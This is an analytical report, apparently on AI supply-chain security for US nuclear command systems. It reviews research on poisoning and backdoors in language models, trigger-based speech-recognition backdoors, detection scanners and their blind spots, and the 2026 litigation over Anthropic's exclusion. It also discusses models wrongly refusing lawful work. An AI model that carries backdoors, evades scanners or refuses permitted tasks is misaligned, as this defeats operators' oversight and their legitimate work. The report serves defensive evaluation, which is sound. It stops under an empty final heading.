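Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. A 2024 experiment found that controlling 0.1 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor. Large models seemed protected because 0.1 percent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that this protection was weaker than it looked. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean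 text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training data.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

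It is unclear how far this applies to nuclear systems. Gibberish is a simple failure that everyone would notice, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behavior would take more documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The models were also much smaller than today's best.

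The result matters most for models that learn from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. A warning model would probably learn from military recordings that outsiders can't reach. But if a small, fixed number of bad examples is enough to corrupt that model too, one dishonest employee of a labeling contractor could supply them.

Ordinary testing may not reveal a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", models that behaved well in standard safety evaluations but switched to harmful behavior in particular circumstances, such as when their instructions mentioned a certain year. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior.

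### What detection tools can find

Backdoored language models tend to memorize the data that poisoned them. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, gets a model to reproduce fragments of that data, then searches them for phrases that affect the model the way backdoor triggers do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

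A clean scan would be useful evidence. If an evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model contains such a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that to about 1 in 800, because the scanner misses about 12 percent of them. But these figures apply only to the kind of backdoor tested. The scanner is less reliable when the hidden behavior varies, such as writing insecure code, and a capable attacker could choose that kind. Microsoft tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and none that process images or sound. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that the supplier offers only over a network.

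*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner, which correctly flagged three backdoored models but also flagged all five clean ones. An evaluator can use a tool like this to justify rejecting a model but never to justify accepting one.

Other methods provide partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that found phrases resembling a sleeper agent's trigger. None of them set off the hidden behavior, but an evaluator would learn from them roughly where to look. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers made two models switch languages after a trigger and found internal signals that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of those signals did not control the behavior, so blocking them would not necessarily have stopped it.

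A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates than to find beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled experiments in which simple monitors of internal activity almost perfectly identified when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave, without using any information about the trigger. Officers in a warning center could use such a monitor to decide when to disregard the model, but they would then have to manage without it during a possible attack.

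### Hypothetical example: a model that combines warning data

Suppose a contractor has trained a model to compare satellite and radar data and estimate the chance that an object is an attacking missile. Officers see the estimate on their main display.

The secretary would probably have to develop a mitigation strategy for this model, because NC3 normally includes missile warning and a president can't decide on a response without it. But the neighboring section 1656, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, lists "integrated tactical warning and attack assessment" separately from NC3. A lawyer could argue that Congress considered them different things, and that a warning model falls only under missile defense, where the duty doesn't apply. That argument is weak, and the department could settle the question by classifying the program as NC3 from the start.

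Instruction 5200.44 directs program offices to the suppliers of hardware, software and firmware. Read literally, that list would leave out whoever labeled the training data, even though they are the suppliers most worth investigating in this example.

Suppose the training data contain a million labeled recordings, and someone has deliberately mislabeled 250 of them so that the model treats a certain kind of launch as harmless. The number 250 comes from the experiments on language models, and nobody has published one for warning models. The poisoned model may have no trigger to find, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is useless against poisoning that works without one.

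An evaluator could have experts relabel a random sample of 10,000 recordings. The sample would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 250 deliberately mislabeled recordings, and on average would include two or three. But if honest labelers make mistakes 1 percent of the time, the sample would also contain about 100 ordinary errors, and the deliberate ones would look just like them.

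Evaluators would do better to concentrate on the recordings that matter most. If only 5,000 show missile launches or events that resemble them, two teams from different organizations could label every one and investigate each disagreement. Evaluators could also train a second model on the new labels and compare the two models' answers on past events. These checks would have a good chance of exposing tampering with the labels, but not with the recordings, because both models would be trained on the same ones.

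Whether the program could get a waiver depends on what counts as a known vulnerability. Hardly any important model could qualify if the term covers the general difficulty of ruling out backdoors, but an unexamined model could easily qualify if it covers only specific defects.

A more useful test would be to switch the model off, or have it give confident wrong answers, in an exercise like those in a fail-safe review. If officers still reach the right assessment in time from the raw sensor data, a waiver might be reasonable. If they don't, the model is too important to go without an evaluation.

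The same exercise would identify mitigations. Officers would keep a display of sensor data that bypasses the model, the older rule-based software would run alongside it, and the model would be unable to cancel an alarm. These measures also protect against accidental errors, so they are worth having even if nobody tampers with the model.

### Hypothetical example: a tool for continuity of government

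Suppose that an attack has destroyed much of Washington and staff at a backup site are receiving hundreds of messages by radio, satellite and telephone. An AI tool transcribes the calls, ranks the messages by urgency and estimates whether callers are who they claim to be. The program clearly relates to continuity of government, so the duty to develop a mitigation strategy applies.

Besides the layers in the table, its supply chain includes recordings of officials' voices and a current list of who holds which office. Someone could do as much harm by altering the list as by altering the model.

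#### Lost connections

If the model runs in a commercial data center, an attack may cut off the tool just when it is needed. The data center, its power supply and the link to the backup site would all have to survive. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of surviving, the tool would work only about half the time, but a large attack could easily destroy all three together.

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI, directs agencies to use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A contract can deter a supplier from switching off a service, but it can't keep the service running if a cable is cut. For this tool, only a complete copy at the backup site would be adequate.

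The military often remains dependent on the companies that supply its software. According to *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025), Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, which uses it to analyze imagery and other sensor data. The Fiscal Year 2026 defense act prohibits the Defense Department from buying missile interception as a subscription service, but Toh notes that it doesn't restrict subscriptions for surveillance and targeting software.

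#### Voices

Voice-cloning software can imitate an official from public recordings. Suppose an enemy makes nine fake calls for every real one, and a voice-verification tool accepts 98 percent of real callers and 5 percent of fakes. Almost a third of the callers it accepts would be fakes. Verifying callers with secret codes instead largely avoids this problem.

Tampering could also make the tool misreport what a particular official said. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered speech-recognition models so that they produced false transcripts only for one person's natural voice. Two of the models replaced that person's words with the attacker's chosen phrase 90 and 97 percent of the time, and rarely or never did so for other speakers. The attacker needed access to the model only during fine-tuning. Another version added or removed the word "not", which could reverse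 an order while leaving a transcript that reads naturally.

An evaluator could test such a tool on thousands of volunteers and find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the evaluator would have to test it on recordings of every person in the line of succession, have people check the transcripts, and repeat the test whenever a new official joined the line. Comparing the tool with the original model might also help. In one of the altered models, the error rate on a standard set of recordings rose from about 7 to 13 percent, which an evaluator could notice, but in another it rose only from about 9 to 10 percent.

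More training on clean data removed the backdoor. Disguising speakers' voices made the backdoor activate less often, but a prepared attacker could get around this. A tool that has to recognize voices also can't use disguised ones.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes secure-phone requirements for people in sensitive national security jobs. Encryption protects a call as it travels between two phones, but it does not protect the words from an altered model that transcribes them at the receiving end.

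#### Succession

Even perfect voice recognition would not settle the most important question, whether the caller is now acting president. The tool might correctly identify the caller as the secretary of state, but the secretary becomes acting president only if everyone earlier in the line of succession is dead or unable to serve. Confirming that requires evidence about those people, which the caller's voice does not provide.

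Message sorting could therefore be more dangerous than voice matching. Even without tampering, the secretary's call could go to the top of the list while a garbled radio message reporting that the vice president is alive on an aircraft comes fortieth. Staff might treat the secretary as president before anyone reads the other message, and the forces could then receive orders from two people who each believe they are in charge.

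This risk would be lower if staff saw every message that mentions a person in the line of succession, however the message was ranked, and someone checked off each name before anyone recognized a successor. Ordinary software can do most of this by searching for names and titles, though it would miss a message in which both were garbled.

#### Waiver and mitigation

The secretary could not honestly waive the evaluation for a version that depends on a remote data center, because that dependence is a known vulnerability with severe consequences. The case for a waiver is stronger for a local version if codes determine whether an order is genuine, staff can listen to the original audio, and exercises show that staff can do the work by hand. These safeguards would also be consistent with the policy on validating orders in section 1638(b).

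### Which safeguards would help

A component list is the natural first step, because evaluators can't examine suppliers they don't know about. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the Group of Seven published the minimum contents of such lists for AI. Compliance Alliance's *CISA Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026), which reprints the announcement, compares the lists to an "ingredients list". The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out, so the department would have to require the lists in its contracts. The contract for the warning satellites had no such requirement. A list shows where a dataset came from but not whether its contents are sound.

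To prevent substitution of a model's weights, the developer or an evaluator attaches a digital signature to the approved file, and the system loads only a file that matches the signature. This is an inexpensive and effective defense against someone who alters the model after approval, but it doesn't detect a model that was poisoned before signing.

Freezing a model's version stops the supplier from changing it without notice, so an evaluation remains valid for the model in use. But it also leaves known faults in place until someone evaluates a replacement, and it conflicts with the administration's wish for speed. NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models rapidly, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the Fiscal Year 2027 defense act included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. Nuclear warning should be an exception to rapid replacement, which is reasonable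 for office software.

Hosting the model on government computers with no outside connection prevents remote shutdown and makes theft and tampering harder. The Fiscal Year 2026 act takes a smaller step in this direction by barring individuals in certain countries from the department's sensitive cloud systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Isolation does not disable a backdoor already in the model, because the trigger can arrive in the ordinary data the model has to process.

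NSPM-11 also calls for diverse suppliers. A second supplier is useful if the first goes bankrupt or withdraws its service. It gives less protection against poisoning, because companies that train on the same public web pages may collect the same poisoned documents. Two suppliers would give better protection if they also used separate fine-tuning data and labelers.

Extra training on clean data might remove some backdoors, as it did in the speech experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a specialized method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But extra training may not work, and it produces a new model that needs its own evaluation.

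Every update would need some evaluation. If a supplier releases a version every two months and an evaluation takes three, a program that always installs the latest version will never run one that has passed. Evaluators could save time by testing each update only as much as the change requires. A new display color might need only a quick check, while new weights would need a full set of behavioral tests and a new exercise with the officers who use the model.

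Frozen, signed weights and a separate display of sensor data would be a good choice if the department could adopt only two of these measures for the warning model. The first ensures that a known model is in use, and the second limits the harm if that model is bad. For the continuity-of-government tool, a local copy is the first priority, because the other safeguards don't help if the tool can't run.

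### Are the existing rules broad enough?

Officials could reasonably argue that AI needs no special treatment in section 1659. The section covers every supply-chain vulnerability of a covered program, which includes poisoned datasets as well as counterfeit chips. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the March 2026 guidance is not meant to stand alone and that general supply-chain risk management still applies. A law that named particular AI threats might also soon be out of date.

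The best evidence for this argument is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which sets cybersecurity rules for all national security systems. President Trump signed it on June 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It contains almost nothing specific to AI, but it lets a committee of senior officials issue binding directives, makes federal technical standards the minimum, and requires every agency to keep an inventory of its systems. The NSA's director can order emergency action against a suspected threat. These provisions would all apply to a system that contains an AI model.

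Congress has also begun to name AI threats in law. Section 1512 of the Fiscal Year 2026 defense act, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide AI security policy by June 16, 2026, covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. A report on the department's practices was due to the armed services committees by August 31. Section 1513 requires a security framework that covers data poisoning and counterfeit parts, and directs the department to bind its AI contractors to that framework through purchasing rules. The framework must build on existing cybersecurity frameworks, which supports the officials' argument.

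These provisions have weaknesses. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report but none for the framework, and it requires the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Neither section singles out nuclear systems. The strictest contractor requirements must offer protection similar to that for national security systems, but NC3 systems are already national security systems.

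The NSA's May 2025 guidance on data security is more practical. In announcing it, NSA (2025) called data "a vital element of the AI supply chain". The guidance identifies three kinds of risk and makes ten recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). One of the risks is that large outside datasets may contain bad data. NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. Those methods could matter more to an evaluator than another broad legal duty, though some may be classified.

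The officials are right about the law's scope. But its broad wording doesn't give an evaluator a way to examine a model's weights, and section 1659 required only one evaluation, years before a program might add a model. NSPM-12 requires an annual inventory of systems, but replacing the model inside a system would not change the number of systems.

Two recent proposals would give the department more information. The House committee's draft for Fiscal Year 2027 included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress could address the timing problem directly by amending section 1659 to require an evaluation before a covered program first relies on an AI model and again whenever the model's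 weights change.

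## The 2026 order to remove Anthropic's models from US defense systems

In March 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products from every system, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. An evaluation under section 1659, by contrast, starts with a program and examines its suppliers. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

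### The contract dispute

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's military usage policy allowed work that its commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations. The military policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch the strike by itself.

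In the fall of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a new Defense Department platform, officials demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

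The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

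### Two accounts of a conversation about missiles

One disputed exchange concerned a nuclear attack. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to a defense official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this, and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

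Michael later gave the California court a more general account. In a declaration dated March 24, he wrote that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. Lin treated this as an offer to allow exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy.

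Relying on a phone call would be unworkable for missile defense, which may have only minutes to act. But probably neither restriction applied, because an interceptor that destroys an unmanned missile kills nobody. Whichever account is true, the contract could have removed the doubt by expressly allowing missile defense.

### The designations and the removal memo

In a social media post on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

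Michael wrote a four-page risk analysis dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and gave contractors the same period to stop using them on defense work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates her memo March 6, while Lin dates it March 5. Either date would have put the deadline at the start of September. CBS lists nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare among the key systems affected.

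Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". The office requesting the exemption also had to submit a plan to reduce the risk.

Nuclear weapons and missile defense are also two of the four subjects of section 1659. CBS reports no reference to that section. The overlap is weak evidence of a link, because almost any list of the department's most important systems would include nuclear weapons.

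The memo also doesn't show that Claude was part of NC3, because an order covering every system would include some that never contained Claude. A person familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS that its main task was sorting and summarizing intelligence reports, and other sources said the military was using it in the war on Iran.

The clearest public connection to nuclear weapons involves the Department of Energy. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Some work funded by the agency therefore probably used Claude. But the agency also does scientific research and works against the spread of nuclear weapons, so the orders don't show that anyone had put Claude into a weapon or a launch system.

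### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth relied on two laws, both of which work differently from section 1659. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, out of concern in 2010 that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit quotes section 4713's definition of supply chain risk in full in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Lin quotes the definition in section 3252.

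| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Section 1659 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from certain information technology purchases | Evaluate nuclear and related programs |
| Whose conduct matters | "An adversary" | "Any person" | Not specified |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product | Not specified |
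| What the secretary must determine | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same | What the program's vulnerabilities are |
| Supplier's chance to respond first | Not in the statute | Yes, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay | None |
| Result | The supplier loses business | The supplier loses business | A finding, and for some programs a mitigation strategy |

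Excluding a product and evaluating it are separate processes, and neither requires the other. Suppose a program has run a frozen copy of Claude on government computers for a year, and evaluators have found only minor problems. Under an exclusion order, the program would still have to remove it. If the program then installed an unexamined model from a favored supplier, it would comply with the order, but evaluators would understand the new system less well than the old one.

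Neither law lets the secretary forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his announcement.

### Two courts, opposite results

Legal challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

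| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which designation? | Section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements | Section 4713 |
| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition? | No, because the law targets covert attacks by adversaries | Yes, because the law requires no hostile motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
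| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could then contest the decision |
| Did the evidence support the designation? | No, the reasons were implausible and appeared to be a pretext | Yes, the department had "ample support" |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The designation stands |

The wording of the two laws explains some of the difference. One refers to "an adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company in an open contract dispute. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which certainly includes such a company, so the remaining question under that section was whether the company might "manipulate" a product.

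CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority of the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

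Henderson argued that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions of the law pointed to other threats.

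Henderson's reading fits the text better. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage", and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. Katsas reasonably replies that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and could have attached it to all of them.

#### Speech or contract terms?

The judges also disagreed about motive, although they considered much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas' reasoning. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept expanding its relationship with the company. Officials continued to negotiate even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when the talks over the contract clause failed.

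Lin focused on the last few weeks. The department's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's analysis also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown.

The timing can't settle the question, because Amodei's statement both refused the clause and publicly criticized the government. Michael's analysis is better evidence, but it supports both sides, since he blamed the usage restrictions as well as the press coverage. The scope of the first announcements favors Lin's view. Barring every company that sells to the military from buying anything from Anthropic would do little to protect a military network, but it would be an effective punishment. Katsas was reviewing only the narrower exclusion under section 4713, which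 is easier to explain as a contract decision. Henderson did not decide the free-speech question, because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion.

### Appeals and removal by December 2026

The legal position changed several times during the 180 days. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two announcements, but left the department free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted financial harm to one company with "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

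Lin's final judgment came exactly six months after Trump announced a six-month phase-out. It ended the government-wide ban and the bar on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The September decision left the section 4713 exclusion in place, so the department can still keep Claude out of the purchases that law covers and stop contractors from using it for that work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Another appeals court had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March order, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

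The Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. It is not publicly known how far the removal has progressed, how many exemptions Davies has granted, or whether any of them concern nuclear systems. The removal may be incomplete even in intelligence work. Lin cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

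### Vendor access

In his March 2 analysis, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Either would be a serious danger in any nuclear system. This warning was the department's main argument at first.

It turned out to be wrong for the models the department was using. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it hands over a finished model and then cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. It can't see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test each version before they approve it for use.

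By March 24, Michael had turned to a different risk, that a future version might be corrupted before delivery. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The new argument was harder to refute because nobody can inspect a model that doesn't exist yet. But the department decides when to install each version, so it could have refused the next one or tested it longer without removing the one already in use.

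The D.C. Circuit majority relied mainly on a third concern, the limits that Anthropic trains into its models. Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

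Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. He said the dispute had left the department uncertain that the model would perform as needed. Lin described the same episode as a comment by one Anthropic executive to a software supplier. She noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

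### Black boxes and trust

According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, meaning that nobody can fully see how it reaches its answers. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. Both points are correct, and research on backdoors gives the department good reason not to rely entirely on the tests it runs before installing a model.

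But they apply to every large language model. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would therefore leave this risk about the same, and might temporarily increase it, because staff would know less about the new model's faults.

Lin concluded that only "trust" still distinguished Anthropic from its competitors. She did not think a supplier became a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, and she found no concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

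A supply-chain review should still consider whether a supplier can be trusted. Two suppliers may deliver files that look equally clean, and an evaluator who can't interpret a model's weights has to judge which supplier is more likely to have tampered with its model. Program offices ask intelligence analysts about the makers of critical parts for this reason. Foreign control, false statements to inspectors or a record of secret changes would all be good reasons for suspicion. Open refusal of a contract clause is a poor reason, because a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep the work.

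Henderson made a similar point in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The government's conduct also suggests that it did not regard Anthropic as a likely saboteur. Michael was still trying to complete a deal the day after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos.

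### Is a usage limit a security risk?

Whether a supplier's usage limit creates an operational risk depends on how the limit works. A limit written into a contract doesn't stop the software from working. Anthropic couldn't detect or block violations of its military usage policy, so an officer who ignored the policy would have had a legal problem, but the model would have kept working. A written limit mainly becomes an operational risk if officers hesitate over what it allows, or if the supplier responds to a dispute by refusing to provide the next version.

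A limit trained into the model can stop a task immediately. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, and a headquarters sends it 5,000 requests during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is more than 99 percent. Such a refusal would be dangerous if nobody could do the task by hand, and otherwise a nuisance.

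Refusals are a particular concern for nuclear work. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists making nuclear weapons among the tasks Anthropic has disabled, and Claude Sonnet refused to answer Touchent's direct questions about nuclear strikes. A warhead engineer or war planner might run into these limits while doing lawful work. A government version could behave differently, so evaluators would have to test the exact model on the real task.

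A supplier could accept an "all lawful uses" clause in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, because signing a contract doesn't change the model's weights. The department would be better protected if it set a measurable limit on wrongful refusals, tested the model against that limit before accepting it, and gave staff a way to continue without the model.

Supporters of the government's position object to the supplier's attitude as well as its software. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an AI supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed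 briefs supporting Anthropic.

The uncertainty Thayer describes is real, but a usage limit can also be a safety warning. Amodei's main argument about autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes. If an aircraft parts maker said a bolt was unsafe above a certain load, a buyer would be unwise to treat the warning as the defect. Anthropic objected to surveillance on grounds of rights as well as reliability, so the comparison is weaker there. In both cases the department was free to buy from another supplier. Lin accepted this, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier.

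### Finding a model inside other software

Davies' order relied on contractors being able to find every use of Claude. Direct purchases are the easiest to find because the company has a contract and a bill. Uses further down the supply chain are harder to find. For example, a program for sorting maintenance reports might send text to a second company's service, which uses Claude through a large cloud provider. The contractor's network records would show traffic to the service or the cloud provider but would not identify the model.

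Component lists could identify the model if every company in the supply chain kept its list up to date. Without such lists, the contractor has to ask each supplier, which may have to ask its own suppliers.

The order is even harder to apply to code written with Claude's help, because the finished program can run without the model and there may be nothing left to detect or remove. A strict reading of the order might require engineers to rewrite working software, which could introduce new errors without making the software harder to sabotage. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products that contained work done with Anthropic's tools. Regulations under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally, but Davies extended her order to all defense contracts.

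Unclear rules encourage companies to remove too much. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Before Lin's March order, one of Anthropic's partners had already replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

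### What sudden removal does to reliability

When Davies wrote her memo, Anthropic was the only company whose AI models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS. OpenAI had just signed its own agreement. The department therefore had to replace its only established supplier during a war.

Staff who have used a model for two years know many of its mistakes. Suppose they have learned that it overlooks about 2 percent of important intelligence reports, and they check for the kinds it tends to miss. A new model finds all 100 important reports in a test. By the rule of three, it probably misses less than about 3 percent, so it might be better or worse than the old one. It may also miss different kinds of reports, which the staff's existing checks would not catch.

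A fixed deadline makes this worse, because testing is easier to cut short than installation. Running both models side by side for several months would show where their outputs differed, but it would also keep the excluded supplier's model in use for longer.

Davies' exemption rule recognized the problem, but the systems most likely to qualify were those that depended most on Claude. A supplier the department called an "unacceptable" risk might therefore remain where a failure would do the most harm. Section 1659 has the opposite rule, letting a program avoid evaluation only if its known vulnerabilities would have minimal consequences. Both rules make sense for their purposes, because a program may need more time to replace a part it depends on, and that dependence is also a good reason to examine the part closely.

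For a nuclear system, the required plan to reduce risk would matter more than the exemption. Safeguards that suit any AI component, such as freezing the model version and practicing without the model, would also suit Claude.

### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

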